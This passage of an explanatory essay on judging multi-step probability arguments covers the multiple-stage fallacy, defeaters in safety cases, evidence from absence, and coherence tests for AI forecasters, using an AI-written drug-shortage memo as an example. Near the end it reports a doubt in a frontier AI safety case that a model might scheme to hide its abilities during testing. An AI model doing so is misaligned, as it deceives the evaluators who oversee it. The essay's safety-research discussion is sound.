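Carlsmith had also reworded his steps as reasons why humanity will be fine, in case the gloomy wording was affecting the numbers. Soares replies that this doesn't fix the problem. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one where the disaster requires every condition to hold, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe is conjunctive. Reworded as a case for survival, it becomes disjunctive, because the failure of any one step saves humanity. If all six steps have even odds, the chance of catastrophe is 1/64 and the chance of survival is 63/64 under either wording.

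Soares wants a conjunctive argument for survival instead. In his example, which uses numbers that are not his own, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture is competent (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. His later essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) puts the chance of ruin above 90% and treats survival as the outcome that requires many things to go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly criticizes Carlsmith for asking how a catastrophe would happen rather than how the world would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

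Carlsmith answers that people might survive without all three conditions. For instance, if the problem is easy, a mediocre research community could solve it, and it might not take 20 years. The survival argument therefore treats optional conditions as required, a flaw that Yudkowsky's critics of staged arguments look for first. Carlsmith thinks claims differ in how many separate things must actually happen for them to be true. For someone to win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats him, several things must happen, and a forecaster should multiply their probabilities.

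*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that listing many routes to disaster can also make disaster look too likely. Twenty independent routes with a 2% chance each give a 33% chance of disaster. If the forecaster instead gives each route 5%, because anything lower feels overconfident, the chance of disaster rises to 64%.

### The case for multiplying anyway

The dispute is about the numbers people put into the chain rule, since the rule itself is a theorem. How often those numbers are too low is an empirical question. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter saw no particular evidence that the error is common, and another recalled top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project using the method all the time. Others complained that critics can use the word "fallacy" to dismiss a staged estimate without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky had dismissed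 an estimate by Jeff Kaufman in roughly this way. Kaufman had multiplied some 30 probabilities to estimate the chance that freezing a body for later revival would work. Because he had listed his steps, readers could argue with them, and he later built a revised model that dropped the steps he thought very likely to succeed.

People also make the opposite mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, which is called the conjunction fallacy. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations, and the average was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made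 the story more convincing, even though an extra condition can only lower the probability. A risk argument that reads like a good story can lead people to the same error, and splitting it into steps is the obvious defence. For this reason, Carlsmith warns that readers may not see how much an argument requires when it has very few premises.

*The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) connects the two mistakes. People may fail to multiply independent chances because they are used to treating each success as evidence for the next. That habit would help them forecast an election, where one success makes the next more likely, but would mislead them about independent events such as coin tosses.

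A recent exchange shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has avoided the error. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training fails, 60% that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and 20% that the systems can't defeat humanity. He wrote that he had conditioned each figure on the failure of the earlier safeguards, and that "errors are possible in both directions".

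Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accuses him of all three errors and argues that intending to condition doesn't prove that he did. The figures give this some support. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than it looked, so better methods and a timely shutdown are also less likely to work. Lowering their chances of success to 50% and 40% raises the answer from 2.6% to 6.5%. Harms also gives an example in which carelessly splitting a forecast into stages exaggerates the danger. A forecaster who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years will conclude that it has a 63% chance of dying out.

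### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists have mostly studied how people judge an event split into alternatives, where the probabilities of the parts should add up to that of the whole. Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, predicts that people's estimates for the parts will add up to more, because naming a possibility brings reasons for it to mind. In one experiment, students put the chance that a random American death had a natural cause at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and their average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, which total 73%.

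People also underrate whatever a list leaves out. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With the full diagram, people gave "all other problems" a share of about 8%. Removing branches that had received another 39% should have raised that share to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. A reader of the drug memo could similarly underrate the routes it leaves out.

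Neither experiment tests a chain of required steps. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) looked for evidence on chains and found little. In a 2006 review that niplav quotes, Lawrence and colleagues reported that few researchers had compared split forecasts with whole ones. Splitting had helped people forecast a series of figures when they estimated its trend and seasonal pattern separately. They warned that splitting could reduce accuracy if the parts were harder to judge than the whole, or if the extra judgments tired people out.

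niplav tested GPT-4 on 100 Metaculus questions that had resolved after its training. One prompt asked only for a probability. The other asked the model to list necessary and sufficient factors, estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply. The average logarithmic score, where zero is perfect, was −0.439 for direct forecasts and −0.206 for forecasts split into factors. These scores are equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 64% and 81% respectively. niplav had expected the split forecasts to score worse.

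The test didn't compare the two methods fairly, though. The direct prompt told the model to write only a number, while the split prompt gave it room to reason. niplav suspects that the extra room to reason explains the gain, and that plain step-by-step reasoning would do better than the split prompt. Also, if most of the questions resolved "no", any method that pushes probabilities towards zero would have scored well. Still, this single test on a 2023 model shows that multiplying doesn't always ruin a forecast.

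A newer design avoids multiplying the probabilities of the steps. In a prompt from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), one AI agent writes up to five subquestions and other agents forecast them. These other agents don't know the main question, so they can't adjust their answers to reach a preferred overall forecast. The first agent then uses their answers as extra input to its own forecast. But the other agents won't assume that earlier steps have happened unless the subquestion includes that condition.

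The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument provided the closest thing to a test of the fallacy on an AI risk estimate. Their median for the whole claim was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. This gap is consistent with the fallacy but doesn't establish it, because the product of the group's medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products even if everyone multiplies perfectly. In an earlier round, when the forecasters worked alone, their median for the whole claim was 0.3%, lower than the 0.9% product of their medians for the steps.

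Each forecaster's own figures are more informative. In that earlier round, 17 forecasters gave one clear number for every step and for the whole claim. For 13 of them, the overall estimate was about equal to the product of the steps, so they had probably multiplied to get it. Three gave a higher overall estimate and one a lower one. In the case with the largest gap, the steps multiply to 0.007%, but the forecaster's overall estimate was 5%. That forecaster may have been allowing for other routes, or may not have believed the product. Everyone in the survey had been asked to compare the product with a direct estimate, but an overall estimate calculated by multiplying the steps isn't an independent check on the product.

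### Checks for a long chain

A reviewer of the drug memo can combine some of its steps and see whether the total changes. The last three steps imply that if the plant halts, the chance that hospitals run out is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%. She asks the system for that probability as a single question, in a new session so that it can't multiply the memo's numbers. Suppose it answers 25%. The probability of the whole chain would then be 12.5% instead of 6%. A single question can hide how many things have to go wrong, so the new estimate isn't automatically better. But she now knows to look for a cause that the three steps share, and the rivals' spare capacity is one.

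She can also ask for a staged estimate of the opposite conclusion, that hospitals stay supplied for two years. For that to happen, the country must avoid the memo's chain of events (94%), a contaminated ingredient that stops every maker (say 97%) and a surge in demand that outruns production (say 98%). The product is 89%, which leaves an 11% chance of a shortage, close to the 10.7% that came from adding other routes to the chain. If the product had been 60%, at least one of the two lists would contain a wrong number or an unnecessary condition.

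Finally, she can estimate the chance of the conclusion directly from past cases, without using the steps. Suppose that 2 of the 12 plants with warning letters went on to cause shortages that reached hospitals. That is 17%, but with so few cases a 95% interval runs from about 2% to 48%, so the memo's 6% could still be right. The hospital group will buy extra stock if the chance is above 10%, and only the memo's chain gives a lower figure. Before relying on the 6%, she should find out what happened at the other four plants that halted and why their hospitals didn't run out.

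## Does a gap make the conclusion unlikely or merely unsupported?

The drug memo puts the chance that stocks run out at 0.5. The log behind that figure relies on a claim about the rivals' capacity that the reviewer has already crossed out. Suppose she also asks for the source of the estimate of four months of stock, and the system can't name one. Nothing now supports the 0.5, but the calculation still needs a probability. She could keep 0.5 or replace it with zero or a base rate, and her choice affects what the hospital group should do.

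### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of attacking a belief. A rebutting reason supports the opposite conclusion. An undercutting reason shows that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, without supporting the opposite one. In his best-known example, someone thinks an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. Red and white things both look red under that lamp, so she loses her reason for thinking the object is red but gains no reason to think it is some other colour. If the manufacturer told her that it paints all these objects white, that would rebut her belief.

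The missing source undercuts the memo's stock step. Warehouse records showing eighteen months of supply would rebut it.

It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because someone argued for it badly. One version is called denying the antecedent. For example, a city will ration water if its reservoir is below a fifth of capacity on 1 June. If the reservoir is half full that day, it doesn't follow that the city won't ration, because a burst main could still force it to. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) includes this point in its rules for checking safety arguments, under which a false premise leaves the conclusion unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. A false premise does refute a conclusion that can be true only if the premises are.

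A forecaster can usually say more than that the conclusion is unsupported. A half-full reservoir makes rationing less likely, since low water is the usual cause. How much less likely depends on the other-route probability, the chance that something other than low water leads to rationing. If that chance were zero, the inference would be valid.

The effect of a gap also depends on how the conclusion is worded. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a gap makes the claim "the argument establishes that the system is safe" false, but leaves open whether the system is safe. Likewise, a reviewer can reject the claim "the memo shows that the chance of a shortage is above 10%" without having any view on whether the chance is above 10%.

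### What the gap does to the drug memo

Suppose the reviewer finds ten past cases in which a main plant halted and rival makers couldn't make up the shortfall. Hospitals' stocks ran out in three of them, so the base rate is 0.3. She counts only these cases because the stock step assumes that rivals can't cover the halt. Including halts that rivals did cover would make the rate too low.

The total was 0.107 with the memo's own figures and an other-route probability of 0.05. The table shows how the total changes when only the stock step is changed.

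| What the reviewer knows about stocks | Stock step | Chance of the chain | Chance of a shortage by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's figure is right | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.107 |
| There is no evidence either way | 0.3 | 0.036 | 0.084 |
| Records show large stocks | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.056 |
| Stocks cannot run out | 0 | 0 | 0.050 |

Someone who treats the missing source as a refutation will use the bottom row and put the chance of a shortage at 5%, but the gap justifies lowering it only to 8.4%. Good evidence of large stocks does lower the total almost to the other-route probability, because the chain then contributes almost nothing.

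Removing a bad argument can raise a forecast as well as lower it. If stocks had run out in seven of the ten past cases, the base rate would be 0.7, so the memo's unsupported 0.5 would be too low and the forecast would rise to 0.13.

### When finding nothing counts against a claim

So far, nobody has looked for evidence about the stocks. If somebody looks and finds nothing, that can be evidence in its own right.

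An argument from ignorance can be a good one, although textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument, but "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has a similar form and can be a good one. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) explains the difference with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The strength of the drug argument depends on how likely the tests were to find side effects if there were any.

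Let h be the prior for the claim, n the chance that the search turns up evidence if the claim is true, and f the chance of a false alarm, where the search turns up such evidence although the claim is false. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the claim is

(1 − n)h / [(1 − n)h + (1 − f)(1 − h)].

Take the claim that stocks would run out in a halt the rivals couldn't cover, with a prior of 0.3. The reviewer searches the hospitals' ordering system for low-stock warnings. Suppose this search would find warnings 90% of the time if stocks were too small, and 5% of the time if they were adequate. She finds none. The probability falls to

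0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.04.

Now suppose that she only searched trade newsletters, which would mention thin stocks 20% of the time. Finding nothing there leaves the probability at

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.27.

The chain's total is 8.4% with no search, 5.5% after the first search and 8.0% after the second. An AI system could describe either search result with the same sentence, "I found no evidence that stocks are low", so a reviewer needs the log to see where the system looked. She can also estimate n by running the same search on past shortages in which stocks are known to have run out and counting how often it would have given a warning.

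How much silence shows also depends on how complete the source is. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) uses the example of a colleague, Smith, who hasn't declined an invitation to the office picnic. If nobody has replied yet, the organiser can't infer anything from this. If everybody has replied, including Smith, the organiser can be confident that he is coming. The more people have replied, the more likely it is that he will be there. A railway timetable is close to complete, so a passenger can infer that a train doesn't stop at a station it leaves out. A newspaper archive is much less complete, so finding no mention of a secret treaty is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

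People seem to be sensitive to these differences. Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate how convincing such arguments were, from 0 to 10, when they concerned a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a timetable. Arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts averaged 3.4, so the students didn't treat them as worthless, and the average in the library case was 6.2. An earlier experiment with 73 people compared evidence for a claim with evidence against it, and also varied the source's reliability. A reliable source raised the average rating from 3.2 to 5.6, while the difference between positive and negative evidence was only about a quarter of a point. The experiments measured people's reactions to such arguments, not accuracy, but the ratings differed in the direction the formula predicts.

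This also means that an unsupported step can be unlikely too. If the system that wrote the memo searched thoroughly in places that would have had stock figures and found no sign that stocks are thin, that is evidence against the step. If it never searched, the step's probability is just its base rate.

### An argument that may be flawed

The reviewer knew about the gap in the stock step. Long technical arguments can also contain flaws that nobody has noticed, and these matter most when the argument concludes that a probability is very small.

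Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

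One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. To estimate the rate for a particular argument, Ord and colleagues suggest assessing the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations separately. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction in one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

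The main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Before it opened, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Even if the chance of disaster given an error were only one in a million, that would add three in a billion to the risk, which is more than the original estimate.

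The safety case turned out to have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction, so every observer will find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is. They corrected for this with evidence about when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The flaw undercut the argument for safety, but the repaired argument gave a lower estimate of the risk than the original. An opponent of the collider who had found the gap in 2000 would have had a good case for asking that it be closed before the machine was switched on, but would have committed the fallacy described above by announcing that the machine was dangerous.

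Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which was about to start when they wrote. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, so if society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the second term would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it would be bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

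That last step is the weak point because it is hard to say how likely a new collider is to destroy the planet when the published safety argument is set aside. Someone who considers that physicists have run many unprecedented experiments without ending the world will find the 0.15% estimate far too high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg admit that nobody has much idea what the probability is. Their formula shows that a reader can't adopt the report's figure as it stands, but it doesn't give another figure to use instead.

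A legal discussion of the same case, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), treats the chance that the assessment is wrong, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100, as most of the upper bound on the risk. The bound is correct, since the second term can't be larger than P(not A), but it would be an absurd estimate of the risk because it would mean that every flawed safety argument ends in disaster.

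Adding an independent second argument helps far more than refining the first. CERN's black-hole analysis gives three arguments. First, any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth. If both claims are wrong, the long lives of dense stars rule out black holes that grow fast enough to be dangerous. The black holes would be a danger only if all three arguments failed. But if the arguments rely on the same mistaken physics, together they provide little more assurance than one would alone.

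### Arguments for safety and arguments for danger

A flaw in an argument moves the estimate of risk back towards whatever the reader would have believed without the argument. The estimate usually rises if the argument was that something is safe, and falls if the argument was that it is dangerous.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a disaster from a new technology at 2% before reading two reports on it. One report puts the chance at one in 100,000 and the other at 30%. She thinks each report has a 20% chance of being badly flawed, in which case she would go back to 2%.

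| | Safety report | Danger report |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk | 0.001% | 30% |
| Risk allowing for a 20% chance of a flaw | 0.4% | 24.4% |
| Risk if the reader finds a fatal flaw | 2% | 2% |

Allowing for a possible flaw multiplies the first estimate by 400 and cuts the second by less than a fifth. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check arguments for very low risks especially hard, even if she has no reason to think their writers are less careful. At the opposite extreme, if a report puts the chance of disaster at 99.999%, the possibility of a flaw matters as much as it does for the safety report.

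Allowing for mistakes in the argument hardly changes a middling forecast unless a flaw is likely. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an error term moves a 10% forecast to 10.001%. The drug memo's forecast is in this range, so the reviewer gains more by checking the memo's steps than by adding a general allowance for mistakes.

A fatal error in an argument is sometimes a reason to move away from the prior. An error like this in a company's safety report may suggest that the company is careless in general, which is a reason to put the risk above 2%. One in an activist's pamphlet might be a small reason to put the risk below 2%. These adjustments are easy to exaggerate, because bad arguments exist for almost every true claim and finding one is usually only weak evidence against the claim.

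### How low can the prior be?

The analysis so far depends on how probable a claim is without the argument offered for it. We could estimate that for the stock step by counting ten past cases, but many arguments about humanity's long-term future rest on claims with no past cases to count, and philosophers disagree about what follows from that.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do today. Longtermism rests partly on the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay low. If the risk stayed high, preventing one catastrophe would mostly delay extinction and save far fewer future lives.

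In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) argues that this hypothesis is implausible before anyone looks at the evidence, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. Some longtermists answer that it only needs a modest probability, such as 1%, because the stakes are so large. Thorstad objects that they don't argue for the 1%. Anyone can name other claims with huge stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas songs. Nobody thinks this deserves 1%, even though nobody has refuted it.

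He also argues that the default probability of a detailed claim about the far future must be very low. Rival accounts of the future can't be true together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than one. People could invent any number of these accounts, but at most 100 of them can have a 1% chance each. The version of the time of perils that supports the largest estimates is a detailed claim of this kind. In that version, the risk is 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and stays low for a million years or longer.

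The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises by name, replies in the discussion under the essay. He says he was objecting to an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that this may count against longtermism. He was never trying to show that the probability is 1%. A claim that is probably false can still matter a great deal, as the risk of a house fire matters to someone buying insurance, so a critic who wants to dismiss the hypothesis has to show that its probability is negligible. Chappell also denies that Thorstad's priors are defaults that others must argue against. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions implausible, including what he takes to be great confidence that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years.

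David Mathers, another commenter, argues that the carols are a bad comparison. There are many more ways for risk to be high and then fall than for everyone to end up tied to a chair listening to carols. Longtermists also argue at length that risk is high now. Most important, people don't want to die, so they will keep trying to reduce the risk, while nobody is working towards the carols. Mathers still thinks the probability is extremely hard to assess and isn't sure that Thorstad is wrong.

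Thorstad answers that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because his arguments there don't establish any particular figure, and that readers can decide for themselves how weak the case for the hypothesis is. This fairly describes academic norms, but it concedes much of Chappell's point. An argument that the evidence is inconclusive doesn't show whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a quadrillion, and the value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on which it is.

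Thorstad is right that we needn't give an unsupported claim a sizeable probability, and "return to the prior" doesn't by itself justify a figure of 1%. But a tiny probability needs support too. If he gets one by treating the parts of the hypothesis as independent, he has the same problem as other long chains of claims, because the parts are probably related. Whatever made extinction risk fall by a factor of 10,000, such as self-sufficient settlements on many planets, would probably also help keep it low.

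Mathers's point about motives is the most useful for a reviewer because it gives a mechanism. Ord and colleagues rely on the same idea when they ask whether their formula implies that people shouldn't drop a pencil, since no argument that pencils are harmless is certain to be sound. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than holding on to it. When the argument for a claim fails, a reviewer should return the claim to a very low prior if it has no mechanism, no comparable cases and a lot of detail, but not if it has a known mechanism.

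*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a related worry about AI, that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost everything. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities have some support, which Thorstad disputes. The paper is more convincing when it argues that people often have to use rough expert judgments because doing nothing is also a choice.

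### How safety engineers record doubts

Engineers who build aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have dealt with gaps like these for decades. They often write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough to use. They call a doubt about any part of this argument a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters.

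*Assurance 2.0* (2020) made the search for defeaters part of writing the case, partly to counter the writers' wish to see their system approved. Each claim is labelled true, false or unsupported. Under the 2024 rules by Bloomfield and colleagues, a defeater's effect depends on whether it only casts doubt on a claim or states its exact opposite.

| Result of investigating the defeater | It casts doubt on the claim | It states the exact opposite |
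|---|---|---|
| The defeater is wrong | The claim stands as before | The claim is true |
| The defeater is right | The claim is unsupported | The claim is false |
| Nobody has settled it | The claim is unsupported | The claim is unsupported |

If the stock figure turns out to include expired vials, the claim that the stocks would last through a halt becomes unsupported, but the stocks could still be large enough. The statement "the stocks would not last through a halt" contradicts the claim directly, so evidence for that statement is evidence against the claim.

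If one claim in a safety case is unsupported, so is every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The engineers must then resolve the doubt, change the system, or explain why the remaining risk is small enough to accept. This strictness makes sense when a company has to show that its system is safe before using it. A forecaster can't apply this rule, because almost every forecast has some open doubt, and calling a forecast "unsupported" doesn't tell anyone how likely a shortage is.

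Some engineers do express their confidence in a case as a number. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple method, which is to count how many of the known doubts, or "defeaters", have been resolved. A case that has answered 12 of its 15 known defeaters gets "12 out of 15". This is not a probability of 80%, since any one of the remaining three could invalidate the case, and a team can improve its score by listing trivial doubts and answering them.

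In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied probabilities to a seven-part fragment of an argument that an AI system can't help criminals carry out cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They thought this would be very hard to reach for claims about the future. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (December 2025) no longer recommended either calculation for general use. Two tests that check for the same fault in different ways should raise confidence, but the old calculations treated them as two more things that could go wrong. Their new method involves working out why an argument has several parts before combining them. Reviewers must also settle every defeater,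 or accept it as a small remaining risk, before anyone assigns a number, which stops a team from hiding a known gap behind a figure like 0.9.

A reviewer of forecasts can copy the record-keeping more easily than the calculations. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 46 papers to list 16 things to document about each doubt, including who raised it and how, which part of the argument it affects, how likely and serious it is, what anyone did about it and what risk remains. The cards also record rejected doubts and the reasons for rejecting them, so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again. So far, the researchers have tried the cards on two example systems but haven't tested whether reviewers who use them do better work.

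### How well AI systems find defeaters

Finding the doubts takes experience and imagination, and several groups have tried using language models to do it. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases, one at a time and with no background on the systems. One was an argument that the Large Hadron Collider's protection system would stop its beams from damaging the machine, for which human analysts had recorded 103 defeaters. The other was an argument that a small drone had enough battery charge to finish its mission, with 20 recorded defeaters.

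The model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. When asked for more ideas about the drone, it suggested five feasible doubts that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might drain its battery dodging interference such as attacking birds, which does happen.

The 17 defeaters the model missed often concerned something a claim took for granted. One claim about the collider was that the protection system would act when it lost a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model assumed it was. This kind of gap matters most in a forecast like the drug memo, where the most important omission was an unstated premise that no shortage could happen by another route.

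GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its miss rate is weak evidence about current systems. The study also didn't measure how many useless doubts the model raised for each good one, though the researchers mention redundant and far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints. A reviewer who receives 40 doubts about a memo, three of them serious, still has to do most of the work, which is sorting the serious doubts from the rest.

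Sorting them is hard even for experts. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed 171 AI-written defeaters for the collider case and a car's cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each one from 0 to 2 on how well it stated the flaw, where the flaw was and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lowest on why the flaw mattered in the cruise-control case, where they gave the same score 56% of the time, compared with 57% expected by chance.

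Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to score defeaters, and it reached an average F1 of 0.84. But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts had scored alike, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it handles those the experts would disagree on, where a reviewer most needs help. The defeater scores also measure how specific and reasonable a doubt sounds, not whether it is correct or how central the flaw is.

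Barrett's team used GPT-4o-mini to estimate the probability that each of eight doubts about the cyberattack argument was right. They asked 50 copies of the model, showed them a summary of the answers and asked again until the answers roughly matched. Seven of the doubts got between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme to hide its abilities during testing, got 19%. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the figures by only 4 to 7 points, but 50 copies of one model can easily make the same mistake. Several of the doubts are also vague. For example, it's unclear what would make "serious attacks may stay undisclosed" false.

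If the eight estimates were right and independent, the chance that none of the doubts holds would be about 0.03%, so the safety argument as written would almost certainly have a gap. That would be a good reason not to rely on it, but it would be only very weak evidence about whether the AI system can help with cyberattacks.

### Deciding what to do about one gap

For a single gap, the reviewer can go through these steps:

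1. Write down the exact claim that has the gap. In the memo, it is that stocks would run out if the plant halted and the rivals couldn't fill in.
2. Decide whether the problem is missing support or evidence against the claim. The missing source for the four months of stock is missing support.
3. If support is missing, replace the step's probability with a base rate from cases where the earlier steps came true. Here that is 0.3. If there are no such cases, use a range and look for a known mechanism before allowing anything but a low figure.
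4. If someone has searched for evidence and found nothing, estimate how often that search would have succeeded, and adjust with the formula. The ordering system's silence would take the step to 0.04, and the newsletters' silence only to 0.27.
5. If there is evidence against the claim, revise the probability by how much better that evidence fits the claim being false. Records of large stocks took it to 0.05.
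6. Recalculate the whole forecast, including the other routes, and see whether the decision changes.

The hospital group will buy extra stock if the chance of a shortage is above 10%. With the other figures unchanged, that chance passes 10% when the probability of the stock step is above about 0.44, so the group would buy under the memo's estimate of 0.5 but not under the base rate of 0.3. The base rate comes from only three cases out of ten, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65, which includes the memo's estimate. The reviewer should therefore mark the step as unsupported and ask the wholesalers for their inventory records before the group decides.

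## Do the AI's probabilities agree with one another?

The reviewer can find a problem in the drug memo without waiting for the wholesalers' records, or two years to learn whether hospitals ran out. The probabilities of the memo's last three steps multiply to 12%, but when the reviewer asked the system for the probability of all three together, it answered 25%. Those figures estimate the same probability, so they can't both be right, whatever happens to the plant.

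A set of probabilities is coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. Because these rules only relate probabilities to one another, a reviewer can test coherence without waiting to see what happens, as easily for a forecast about 2100 as for one about next week.

### A sure loss

If a forecaster's probabilities are incoherent, a trader can offer it a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A forecaster who gives an event 30% should be willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to "the plant halts" and 0.4 to "the plant halts and stocks run out". A trader buys the first ticket from the model for 30 cents and sells it the second for 40 cents. The trader keeps at least 10 cents, because whenever the second ticket pays, the first does too.

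| What happens | Trader collects | Trader pays out | Model's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant keeps running | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| The plant halts and stocks last | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| The plant halts and stocks run out | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

The model loses at least 10 cents in every case. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and Frank Ramsey used the idea in 1926 to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. No such set of bets exists against probabilities that obey those laws.

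### Pricing a violation

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test of AI forecasters. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. A model combined these into groups of logically related questions, such as A, B and "A and B". Forecasters built on 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, answered each question in a separate query.

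Paleka's team put different kinds of violation on one scale by calculating how much a trader could be certain of winning. In their imaginary market, a trader who moves the price of an event from a to p receives ln(p/a) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. The trader chooses new prices for all the linked questions to maximize the profit in the worst possible outcome, and that profit is the size of the violation.

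Suppose a model gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to "not A". The trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p. Adding up the two bets, the profit is

2 ln p − ln(0.5 × 0.4) if A happens, and

2 ln(1 − p) − ln(0.5 × 0.6) if it doesn't.

Raising p improves one and worsens the other, so the worst case is best when they are equal. That happens at p = 0.45, and the trader is then sure of about 0.01. For any pair of answers a to A and b to "not A", the same algebra gives

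violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

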